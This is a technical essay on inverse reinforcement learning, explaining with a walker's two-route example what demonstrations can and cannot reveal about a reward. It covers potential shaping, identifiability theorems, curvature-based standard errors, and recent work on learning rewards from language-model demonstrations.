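A segmentation model gives an energy to every way of assigning classes to the pixels of a photograph. Annotators label the correct classes, not the energies, and fitting adjusts the energies to make those classes probable. Any energy function that predicts the right classes is good enough for segmentation. In reward learning, however, the energy is what we want to know, so a recorded walk is a good label for the walker's behaviour but only indirect evidence about the reward.

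A demonstration shows that the agent took one trajectory and none of the others. A demonstration $\tau$ contributes $R_\theta(\tau) - \log Z(\theta)$ to the log-likelihood, and the rejected trajectories enter through $Z$. What we learn from a demonstration therefore depends on what else the agent could have done. If a flood closes the meadow, the paved path is the only possible trajectory, so the walk has probability 1 under every pair of weights and we learn nothing from it. On a dry day, the same walk is mild evidence that the walker dislikes the meadow path. A rating of the gate would be equally informative on both days.

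### Five walks and five ratings

The two-route example lets us separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the kind of data. The observer has five recorded walks, one of which crosses the meadow. The probability that a walk crosses the meadow depends only on the sum $\theta_{\text{grass}} + \theta_{\text{gate}}$, whose true value is −1. The maximum likelihood estimate of the sum is $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$.

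Suppose the observer instead asks the walker to rate each feature five times, and each rating equals the true weight plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging five ratings divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt5$, so the observer learns each weight with a standard error of about 0.22. Adding the two averages gives the sum of the weights with a standard error of about 0.32, because the variances of independent errors add.

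For $n$ walks, the standard error of the estimated sum is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p = 0.269$ is the true probability of a meadow walk. (This approximation is crude when there are only five walks.)

| Data | Error in the sum | Error in each weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 walks | about 1.0 | no limit |
| 51 walks | 0.32 | no limit |
| 5 ratings of the meadow path as a whole | 0.22 | no limit |
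| 5 ratings of grass and 5 of gates | 0.32 | 0.22 |

About 51 walks determine the sum of the weights as well as the ten ratings of features do. But no number of walks can determine the weights separately, because every walk that meets the grass also meets the gate.

Ratings of the whole meadow path are also labels, but they determine the separate weights no better than walks do. Ratings of features therefore have two advantages over walks. They give a number instead of only a yes or no, and they can apply to a single feature instead of a whole path. The first advantage depends on the assumed noise. If the noise were 5 instead of 0.5, the ten ratings would determine the sum only to within about 3.2, less precisely than five walks would.

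### Steps within a trajectory

Counting steps instead of trajectories can greatly overstate how many choices a dataset records. An observer who recorded the walker's position every second would get 600 state-action pairs from a ten-minute walk, but only one choice, made when the walker left home. After that there is only one way to go, so each later step has probability 1 and adds nothing to the log-likelihood.

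Counting steps can overstate how much evidence demonstrations provide, even when every step is a real choice, because the steps of one trajectory depend on each other. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, discuss a standard bound on how often a copied policy picks the wrong action. The bound shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, but longer trajectories do not improve it in general, even when the learner has only two candidate policies.

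Suppose that fog covers the entire walk on one day in ten, and the observer wants to know how the walker behaves in fog. There is a 35% chance that ten recorded walks contain no fog, and making each walk a hundred times longer doesn't change that.

A driver who passes twenty junctions on one trip reveals more than a walker at a single fork. But the number of steps in a demonstration is only an upper limit on the number of separate choices, which is often much smaller.

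### Demonstrated actions as labels for a policy

Behavioural cloning treats demonstrations as labelled data. Each recorded state is an input, the action taken there is its label, and the learner fits a policy by maximising the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. From the five walks, it would learn a policy that crosses the meadow with probability 0.2, the same probability that the fitted reward predicts.

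Foster and colleagues work out how fast this kind of learning improves. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy, $\pi^\star$ the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ the copy. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that contains the expert's, that the expert never randomises, and that each candidate applies one shared rule at every step. Then, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

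$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $R$ is the range of possible total rewards. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound.

This bound does not include the number of steps $H$, though the range $R$ can grow with $H$ if every step earns a reward. Earlier analyses had an extra factor of $H$, because an early mistake can take the copy into states that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes further mistakes. Foster and colleagues show that fitting log-probabilities avoids this factor if each candidate uses the same rule at every step. They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. The copies' shortfall, measured on a scale that does not depend on episode length, stayed the same or fell slightly in longer episodes.

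The soft-optimal walker randomises, which makes the problem harder. When the expert randomises and rewards arrive at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the episode length.

Inferring a reward requires knowing or exploring the environment, which behavioural cloning does not. Despite this extra information, the guarantees for reward learning used to be weaker than those for behavioural cloning, with errors shrinking only as $1/\sqrt n$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* improves this to $1/n$ for rewards that are weighted sums of features, where the error measures how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the expert's. The known rates for predicting behaviour are therefore similar whether the learner fits a policy or a reward, and demonstrations are no worse for this purpose than the same amount of other labelled data.

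A cloned policy's log-probabilities can serve as a reward. The same paper proves that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to min-max reward learning in which the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of the candidate policies. In the two-route example, this gives the meadow choice a reward of $\log 0.2 \approx -1.61$ and the paved choice $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$. The exponentials of these rewards, 0.2 and 0.8, sum to 1, so there is no partition function to compute.

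This reward reproduces the walker's habits exactly, but it assigns nothing to grass or gates, so it transfers no better than the cloned policy. The general reason, according to Dai and Du, is that a fitted policy already incorporates the effects of later steps.

### Rewards fitted to pairwise comparisons

Supervised learning can also produce a reward without anyone stating reward values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many such choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

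$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(b) - r(a)\big)}.$$

Dai and Du explain that if an answer's probability among all possible answers is $\exp(r)/Z$, then $Z$ cancels when the formula compares only $a$ and $b$. This makes comparisons much easier to work with than demonstrations. The rejected alternative is recorded, so the learner does not need to plan or sample to find out what the person turned down.

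With the walker's true totals of −1 for the meadow and 0 for the paved path, the formula gives the meadow a probability of 0.269, the same as before. When there are only two paths, each walk is a comparison between them, so five walks give exactly as much information as five comparisons.

Demonstrations and comparisons differ when there are more options. A demonstration in a problem with billions of possible action sequences picks out one of them, which can convey far more than a choice between two sequences, but the observer must account for all the others. In a comparison, the experimenter also chooses which two items to show, rather than recording whatever the agent does. Neither kind of data includes a reward value, so comparisons are more like demonstrations than like ratings.

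### Rewards inferred from language-model demonstrations

Demonstrations are often plentiful for language models. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes expert demonstrations, such as highly upvoted Stack Exchange answers, as abundant in many fields, while human preferences are slow and expensive to collect. In the language setting, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the trajectory is a complete answer. Behavioural cloning then becomes supervised fine-tuning, the standard method of training a model to predict an expert's answer token by token.

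*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) treats learning from demonstrated answers as inverse reinforcement learning. It notes that its approximate version of the problem approaches the original as the number of demonstrations grows. It also makes the usual argument for inferring a reward, that a fine-tuned model's errors compound once it leaves the demonstrated text. Foster and colleagues' results weaken this argument, because fine-tuning fits log-probabilities with one shared rule for every token, and the extra factor of $H$ disappears in that setting. In their simplified language experiments, performance was largely independent of length, although the pattern was less clear than in the robot and Atari tasks.

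Cai and colleagues fit a reward to expert answers by maximum likelihood. The gradient has the form derived earlier, with answers sampled from the model replacing the expected counts. In practice, the reward comes from a critic that is given one expert answer and one model answer and must identify the expert's. They compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and with training that uses a program to check answers. The comparisons used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and DeepMath-103K, a dataset of roughly 103,000 mathematics problems that they split into training, validation and test sets.

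| Task and model size | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Inferred reward | Answer-checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion (wins against the expert's poem) | 5.9% | 25.0% | not available |

On DeepMath, the untrained model already scored 44.2%, so fine-tuning on the demonstrations as labels brought no gain, while using them to infer a reward brought a large one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the fine-tuned model learned to produce answers directly, while the model trained on the inferred reward also practised writing out its reasoning. On Countdown, the model trained on the inferred reward scored 33.1% when it could write 256 tokens, which is worse than fine-tuning, and 61.3% when it could write 4,096. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from longer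 reasoning, which the inferred reward made it possible to train.

The scores also measure the trained model, not the reward. Cai and colleagues found that an earlier version of their critic, which judged one answer at a time, became no better than chance as the model approached the expert. This is a sign of successful imitation, but such a critic can't be used to describe what the expert values. They list a more interpretable reward as future work.

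In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer a reward for written reasoning. They tested three models on school arithmetic, medical questions and a broad set of science questions. With the best version of the reward picked for each case, the method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine pairings of model and question set. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.1% on arithmetic after fine-tuning, 85.8% with a reward given once per answer, and 38.4% with a reward for every token. They attribute the drop with per-token rewards to errors in the critic, which have more effect when it scores each token separately.

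Their reward was useful beyond training. Using it to pick one of a model's 16 solutions gave higher accuracy than picking at random in 26 of 27 settings. Rewards learned on one set of questions also helped to choose answers on the others. But the method uses the final answer in each demonstration as a label, counting the model's own reasoning as a positive example if it reaches the same answer. In school arithmetic, agreeing with the expert is nearly the same as being right, so some of the success probably comes from ordinary supervision. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) relies on final answers more explicitly, learning a reward from reference answers without any expert reasoning.

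*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) used 100,000 prompts with one demonstration each. The model shares its parameters across prompts, so having only one demonstration per prompt is less of a problem than it sounds. Image datasets similarly have one label per photograph. With this much data, inverse reinforcement learning differs much less from supervised learning in the number of examples it uses.

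Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations, then calculated a reward for each token by taking the model's log-probability and subtracting that of a version saved halfway through training. Without the subtraction, the total reward favours short answers, because log-probabilities are never positive. Further training on the corrected reward produced answers that GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred to the fine-tuned model's in 55% to 67% of comparisons, across four models and three sets of prompts. Without the correction, it preferred them in 40% to 51%. Li and colleagues found that a reward for every token worked better than a single reward per answer, whereas Fanconi and colleagues mostly found the opposite. This may be because fine-tuning provides a label for every token, while Fanconi and colleagues' critic had to infer each token's quality from whole solutions.

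Even 100,000 demonstrations do not reveal the expert's reward. As in the trajectory model, a token's log-probability is its reward plus the change in soft-optimal value. Li and colleagues therefore recover the sum of the two and cannot separate them using the demonstrations. They also prove that a small error in the policy causes an error in the reward that is at most proportional to it. However, the proof adds a penalty that favours one reward over all others, and assumes that the fitted policy matches the expert exactly at the optimum. Under those conditions, the reward at the optimum is the one with the lowest penalty, whatever the demonstrations were.

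## Working out what unlimited demonstrations could determine

An observer with unlimited demonstrations would learn the agent's policy in every state the agent can reach, but nothing more about the reward. The identified set therefore contains every reward that produces this policy. The observer can work out the shape of this set before recording any demonstrations, because it depends only on the environment and the assumed model of the agent.

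The main obstacle is that behaviour determines only the sum of a reward and a change in soft-optimal value. Li and colleagues encountered the same obstacle with language models.

### One reward for every value function

At temperature $\lambda$, the soft-optimal policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$. Taking logarithms and writing out $Q$ gives

$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s).$$

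An observer with unlimited demonstrations knows the left side. The right side contains two unknowns, the reward and the value function, and the first theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that the policy does nothing to narrow down the second. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, any discount factor below 1, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal with $v$ as its value function:

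$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

This is the previous equation rearranged, so no other reward could work. This one does work. Substituting it into the equation that defines the soft-optimal value, $V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$, and setting $V = v$ cancels the terms for the next state and leaves $v(s) + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$ on the right side. The probabilities sum to one, so the logarithm is zero and $v$ solves the equation. The solution is unique because the largest gap between any two solutions is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it must be zero.

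Counting unknowns and equations gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so each state supplies only $k-1$ independent observations, for a total of $n(k-1)$. This leaves $nk - n(k-1) = n$ free numbers, which are the values $v(s)$, one for each state. Villin and colleagues' random environments have 20 states and 5 actions, so a reward has 100 unknowns and unlimited demonstrations supply 80 equations. One of the 20 free numbers doesn't matter, because adding the same constant to every reward raises every value equally and changes no choice. The other 19 are real gaps in what the observer knows about the reward.

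Cao and colleagues derive the same formula for episodes that end after a fixed number of steps. The value function may then differ from step to step, and the observer must know its value at the end. In the two-route example, the value at the shop is zero. If each walk is split into two steps, the walker first sets off from home along one of the paths, then follows it to the shop. The observer must find four rewards from one observation, the 0.269 probability of choosing the meadow. That leaves three free numbers, the values of being at home, in the meadow and on the paved path. The table shows the rewards for three choices of these values.

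| Values (home, meadow, paved) | Set off for meadow | Set off on paved path | Cross meadow | Follow paved path | Meadow total minus paved total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.313, −1, 0 (the true ones) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −1.313 | −0.313 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, 3, −2 | −4.313 | 1.687 | 3 | −2 | −1 |

Under all three rewards, the walker crosses the meadow on 26.9% of walks. The second reward consists of the log-probabilities of the walker's choices, the kind of reward a cloned policy supplies. In the third, crossing the meadow is pleasant, and the walker usually avoids it only because setting off in that direction is so unpleasant. The last column is the same in every row because demonstrations identify the difference between the two totals.

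The policy appears in the theorem's formula only in the term $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Demonstrations determine this term, and the remaining terms range over the same set of functions whatever the policy is. An observer who knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor can therefore list, before seeing any demonstrations, all the ways in which the reward will stay undetermined.

### Potential shaping

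To find out how two rewards in the identified set can differ, write the formula once for a value function $v_1$ and once for $v_2$, and subtract the first from the second. The policy term cancels, which leaves

$$r_2(s,a) - r_1(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad \Phi = v_1 - v_2.$$

This is potential shaping. The function $\Phi$, called the potential, assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to its reward. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the idea in 1999 as a way to change a reward without changing which policies are optimal.

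Suppose we give the meadow a potential of 5 and everywhere else a potential of 0. The walker now gets 5 for entering the meadow and loses 5 for leaving it.

| | Entering | Grass | Gate | Leaving | Meadow total | Probability of meadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Shaped reward | +5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −5 | −1 | 0.269 |

Every walk from home to the shop that enters the meadow also leaves it, so the 5 added on entry and the 5 subtracted on exit cancel. Each walk's total reward is unchanged, and so is its probability. Watching the walker halfway across the meadow doesn't help distinguish the two rewards either, because there is only one way to go. The value of being in the meadow falls from −1 to −6 because the loss of 5 is still to come, but the walker already gained 5 on entering. An observer who found the shaped reward might conclude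 that the walker likes entering meadows and dislikes leaving them, and no number of walks would contradict this.

If rewards are discounted, the bonus for entering the meadow must equal the discounted value of the later penalty. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and one step in the meadow, the penalty of 5 comes one step after entry, so the bonus is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$.

Longer trajectories work the same way. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping changes the total reward of an $n$-step stretch of behaviour by $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the potentials in between cancel. The agent cannot change where it started, so $\Phi(s_0)$ has no effect on its choices. The other term shrinks to zero in an endless discounted run but not in an episode that ends, so Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in any state where an episode can finish. If the walker could end the day in the meadow,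 it would gain the 5 and never lose it. At a temperature of 1, that would make such days about 148 times as likely relative to the others, and the recordings would show the change.

### Chance, unreachable places and scale

Random transitions add another ambiguity when the reward depends on the next state as well as the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues call it $S'$-redistribution. For a given state and action, the rewards for the possible next states can change as long as their average, weighted by the transition probabilities, stays the same.

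In the example of the farmer's coin, suppose the walker receives the whole reward for the meadow on discovering the result, which is −1.5 with no gates and −0.5 with two. The average is −1. Rewards of +3 with no gates and −5 with two have the same average, and they lead to the same behaviour because the walker chooses a path before seeing the gates. But the new rewards describe someone who hates gates. If the reward depends only on the state and action, as in most of this account, it can't be varied in this way, because each choice has only one reward. That reward is an average over the coin's results, though, so it holds only for the farmer's current coin.

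*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme case. Every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent cannot influence where it goes, so it acts at random, as it would if all states had the same reward. The observer can't even tell which trajectories the agent would prefer. The simple trajectory formula for random transitions predicts that trajectories through the higher-reward state are more common than the dynamics allow, so an observer who trusted it would think the reward was identified.

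Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing a soft-optimal policy in every state determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Recorded trajectories determine less, because the reward can also take any value on transitions that never occur. A soft-optimal agent eventually tries every available action, so with unlimited data the only such transitions are those the agent cannot reach. For example, if the map includes an orchard that the agent cannot enter, the observer cannot tell whether the reward for walking there is 1,000 or −1,000.

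Demonstrations from an agent that always takes a best action determine much less about the reward. If the walker always took the paved path, the observer would learn only that the meadow's total is below zero. Because the soft-optimal walker crosses the meadow in 27 walks out of 100, the observer can also work out the size of the total, which is −1.

However, the observer can use that information only if they know the temperature, which Skalse and colleagues take as given in their theorems. Multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same positive number multiplies every soft-optimal $Q$ by that number too, so the policy stays the same. Without the temperature, demonstrations therefore identify at most the ratio $r/\lambda$, and only up to the other reward changes that leave the policy the same.

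For the walker, the logarithm of the odds of taking the meadow is −1, so the meadow's total is $-\lambda$:

| Assumed temperature | Inferred total for the meadow |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 |

A careful walker who mildly dislikes the meadow behaves exactly like a careless walker who strongly dislikes it. The sign of the total is the same at every temperature, and when there are more than two paths, so are the ratios between differences in total reward. In Cao and colleagues' formula, an unknown temperature usually adds one free number to the existing $n$.

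### Rewards that depend only on the state

Restricting the reward can make the identified set much smaller. One common restriction is to let the reward depend on the state but not on the action. The agent then has no immediate reason to prefer one action to another, so all its preferences must come from where the actions lead. With deterministic transitions, if action $a_1$ leads from $s$ to $s_1$ and action $a_2$ leads to $s_2$, then

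$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi(a_2 \mid s)} = \gamma\big(v(s_1) - v(s_2)\big).$$

The observed odds therefore measure the difference in value between two destinations. Each state where the agent has a choice links the states it can lead to. If chains of these links connect all the states, the observer can work out the whole value function, and from it the reward, each up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when transitions are deterministic. The reward can also be recovered when transitions are random, if the agent has enough sufficiently different actions. Their result corrects a similar one from 2018 by Fu and colleagues, whose conditions are insufficient on some readings.

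In the two-route example, the choice at home links the meadow to the paved path, so the observer learns that the meadow's reward is 1 lower than the paved path's. Nothing links home to either path, so the observer could still add 2 to the reward at home and subtract 2 on both paths. The restriction rules out the bonus of 5 for entering the meadow, because that bonus would make the reward at home depend on which way the walker sets off. But the meadow is a single state with a reward of −1, and the restriction doesn't determine how much of that reward comes from the grass and how much from the gate.

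Demonstrations can also sometimes show that the restriction is false. Suppose the same two paths also start from the church. Under a state-only reward, the walker must choose between them with the same odds from both places. If the walker takes the meadow on 27% of walks from home and 50% of walks from the church, no state-only reward fits. In general, there are more equations to satisfy than values to choose, so many policies have no reward of this kind.

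### When the agent has a deadline

Kim and colleagues study agents that act for a fixed number of steps and have the same reward function at every step. They call a reward weakly identifiable if demonstrations determine the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant shared by all trajectories from the same start. They call it strongly identifiable if demonstrations determine the reward for every state-action pair, up to a single constant.

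With deterministic transitions and one starting state, the weak version always holds. In the trajectory model, the logarithm of the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities equals the difference in their total rewards, so an observer can calculate that difference from the probabilities. Recovering the individual rewards from these totals requires solving linear equations. These equations use a matrix with one row for each possible trajectory and one column for each state-action pair, where each entry counts how often the pair occurs in the trajectory. Without discounting, multiplying this matrix by the list of rewards gives the totals. Kim and colleagues show that the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the matrix's rank, or number of independent rows, equals its number of columns.

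For the two routes, the matrix is

| | Set off for meadow | Set off on paved path | Cross meadow | Follow paved path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow walk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paved walk | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Its rank is 2, and it would have to be 4. The individual rewards are not identified.

The answer changes if the walker has time for exactly two steps before dark. The walker starts at home and at each step can stay put or move between home and the meadow. There are again four state-action pairs, but now four possible trajectories.

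| | Stay at home | Go to meadow | Stay in meadow | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, go | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go, stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go, return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows are independent, so the rank is 4, and unlimited demonstrations determine all four rewards up to a constant. Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves two free numbers when there are two states, but here the deadline leaves only one. On the last step there is no future to consider, so the walker's choices depend only on the immediate rewards of staying and going in each place. On the first step, they also depend on the value of being in the meadow or at home for the last step. Comparing the choices on the two steps separates the reward from the value. Potential shaping now changes the walker's choices, because a walker who is in the meadow when darkness falls keeps the 5.

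With no deadline, the same walker would behave the same way at every step, and the two numbers would again be free. The same would happen if the reward could change between the first and second steps. Strong identification therefore depends on assuming that the agent has a fixed reward and knows how much time is left.

Listing trajectories is impractical in a large environment, but Kim and colleagues give a quick test. It uses a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow from one pair to another if the second can directly follow the first. If every point can be reached from every other, transitions are deterministic, and the horizon is long enough, then the reward is strongly identifiable if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single action that leaves the agent where it is makes the graph aperiodic,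 because it creates a cycle of length 1. The test takes time proportional to the number of arrows. It does not apply to the two-route example, because the agent cannot return from the shop, but the rank test does.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences should design the maze so that the mouse can stay still. This only helps if the mouse knows when the trial will end and acts differently as the end approaches. Otherwise, the mouse's policy doesn't depend on the time remaining, and Cao and colleagues' theorem applies.

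Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions if each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states. They also show that a horizon of $d+1$ steps is enough if the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state in at most $d$ steps. The walker can reach the meadow in one step, so this bound gives two steps, as in the example. They caution that learning the policy is harder in this setting because the observer needs many separate episodes instead of one long recording.

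### Rewards built from features

A reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as grass and gates, has only as many unknowns as features. Potential shaping can then remain undetected only if some change in the weights produces it. But the weights may still be ambiguous, because the demonstrator's choices may never separate the effect of one feature from that of another.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a test that finds all such cases. The test uses the curvature matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Two weight vectors produce the same distribution of trajectories if and only if this matrix is zero in the direction of their difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the test for the min-max loss, which agrees with the likelihood on unlimited data.

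To calculate the matrix, let $\bar f(s)$ be the expected feature counts from state $s$ until the end of the episode under the soft-optimal policy, and let $\bar f(s,a)$ be the same counts after the agent takes action $a$. Each choice changes the expected counts by $\bar f(s,a) - \bar f(s)$. Adding up these changes along a trajectory gives a vector

$$Z(\tau) = \sum_t \big[\bar f(s_t,a_t) - \bar f(s_t)\big],$$

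and the curvature matrix is

$$H(\theta) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[Z(\tau)\,Z(\tau)^{\top}\big].$$

The curvature in a direction $\xi$ is $\xi^\top H \xi$, the average of $(\xi \cdot Z)^2$ divided by the temperature. It is zero only if $\xi \cdot Z$ is zero on every trajectory that can occur. In that case, none of the agent's choices affects the expected total of the combination of features given by $\xi$, so demonstrations can't reveal how the agent values it.

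The zero-curvature directions are the same for all values of $\theta$, so the observer can run the test in advance by setting all the weights to zero, calculating the matrix for an agent that acts on those weights, and finding the directions in which it is zero. A weighted sum of the unknown weights is identified if and only if changing the weights in any of these directions does not change the sum.

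With deterministic transitions, $H$ at a temperature of 1 is simply the covariance matrix of the feature counts. In the two-route example, if $p$ is the probability of the meadow, then

$$H = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at zero weights and 0.197 at the true weights, but in both cases the curvature is zero in the direction $(1,-1)$. Raising the weight of grass by any amount and lowering the weight of the gate by the same amount makes no difference to the walker's behaviour. The identified set is therefore

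$$\theta_{\text{grass}} = -1.5 + c, \qquad \theta_{\text{gate}} = 0.5 - c,$$

where $c$ can be any number. Only the sum, −1, is identified.

When transitions are random, the covariance of the raw feature counts can be misleading. With the farmer's coin, a meadow walk has one stretch of grass and either no gate or two. At zero weights, the two matrices are

$$\text{covariance of counts} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

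The covariance matrix is positive in every direction because the farmer adds variation in the number of gates, but this variation doesn't help separate grass from gates. The walker's choice still adds one stretch of grass and, on average, one gate, so the curvature matrix is zero in the same direction as before.

A fitting algorithm does not reveal any of this. Suppose the observer has unlimited walks and runs gradient ascent with both weights starting at zero. As with the five recorded walks, the weights decrease equally, but this time the algorithm stops when their sum is −1, at (−0.5, −0.5). The weight for gates has the wrong sign, even though the predicted frequency of meadow walks is exactly right and no other weights could give a higher likelihood.

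The two gradients are equal at every step, so gradient ascent keeps the difference between the weights at the value the observer started with.

| Starting weights (grass, gate) | Final weights | Apparent attitude to gates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | dislikes them |
| (−1, 1) | (−1.5, 0.5) | likes them |
| (2, 0) | (0.5, −1.5) | strongly dislikes them |

The second row recovers the true weights only because the starting weights already had the right difference. All three results fit the data equally well. In each, the walks determined the sum of the weights, while the observer's starting point determined the sign of the gate's weight.

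## Working out what a few demonstrations leave undetermined

Even an unlimited number of walks would determine only the sum of the walker's two weights, which is −1. With five or fifty walks, an observer's estimate of that sum is imprecise, and sometimes no finite estimate exists.

At a temperature of 1, the walker crosses the meadow with probability $p = e^w/(1+e^w)$, where $w = \theta_{\text{grass}} + \theta_{\text{gate}}$. The likelihood has zero curvature along the difference between the two weights, so we can ignore that difference from here on.

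### From curvature to a standard error

The curvature matrix $H$ shows which directions the data leave completely flat. It also shows how precisely the data fix the other directions. Suppose that transitions are deterministic, the temperature is 1, and the demonstrator is soft-optimal with true weights $\theta^\star$. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the point where the gradient is zero. At the true weights, the gradient is $\tilde f - \mathbb{E}[f]$, the demonstrated average feature counts minus the expected ones. Moving away from the true weights changes the gradient at a rate of $-H$, so

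$$0 = \nabla\ell(\hat\theta) \approx \big(\tilde f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big) - H\,(\hat\theta - \theta^\star), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \hat\theta - \theta^\star \approx H^{-1}\big(\tilde f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

The error in the weights is therefore the sampling error in the feature counts, multiplied by the inverse of the curvature. With deterministic transitions, $H$ is the covariance matrix of the counts on one trajectory, so the average over $n$ trajectories has covariance $H/n$. The covariance of the estimate is then

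$$H^{-1}\,\frac{H}{n}\,H^{-1} = \frac{H^{-1}}{n}.$$

An identified combination of weights $\xi \cdot \theta$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{\xi^\top H^{-1}\xi/n}$. If $H$ has flat directions, we invert it only on the remaining ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more general form for the min-max loss, in which $H^{-1} = H^{-1}HH^{-1}$ becomes $H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the feature counts. That form also covers random transitions and demonstrators who do not fit the model.

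For the walker, $H$ is the single number $p(1-p)$, which gives the standard error used earlier for the sum, $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. The number of walks needed depends heavily on how strong the walker's preference is.

| True sum | Meadow walks per 100 | Curvature | Walks needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.250 | 16 |
| −1 | 27 | 0.197 | 21 |
| −3 | 4.7 | 0.045 | 89 |
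| −5 | 0.67 | 0.0066 | 602 |

A decisive walker reveals little about the strength of the preference. With a sum of −5, the walker crosses the meadow about 7 times in 1,000 walks, and with a sum of −7 about once. The observer can tell the two sums apart only by these rare crossings, and so needs many walks. Yet an engineer would normally look for a consistent expert to give the demonstrations.

The strength of a preference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the true sum is −5, and one observer estimates −4 while another estimates −7. Both predict how often the walker crosses the meadow to within about one percentage point. If roadworks then lower the paved path's total by 5, the walker crosses the meadow on half of all walks, but the first observer predicts 73% and the second predicts 12%.

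### What five walks can show

With only five walks, we can list everything that might happen. The true sum is −1 throughout this table.

| Meadow walks out of 5 | Probability | Estimated sum | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | none | below −0.76 |
| 1 | 38.4% | −1.39 | −3.6 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 28.3% | −0.41 | −2.2 to 1.4 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.41 | −1.4 to 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.9% | 1.39 | −0.8 to 3.6 |
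| 5 | 0.1% | none | above 0.76 |

The intervals in the middle rows extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. They use the curvature at the estimate because the observer doesn't know the true value. For one meadow walk, the curvature is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{5 \times 0.16} = 1.12$.

The most likely result, one meadow walk in five, gives a reasonable estimate but a very wide interval, from 3 meadow crossings in 100 walks to 69. Because this range includes 50 in 100, the observer cannot tell which path the walker prefers. About one time in eight, three or more of the five walks cross the meadow, and the observer wrongly concludes that the walker prefers it.

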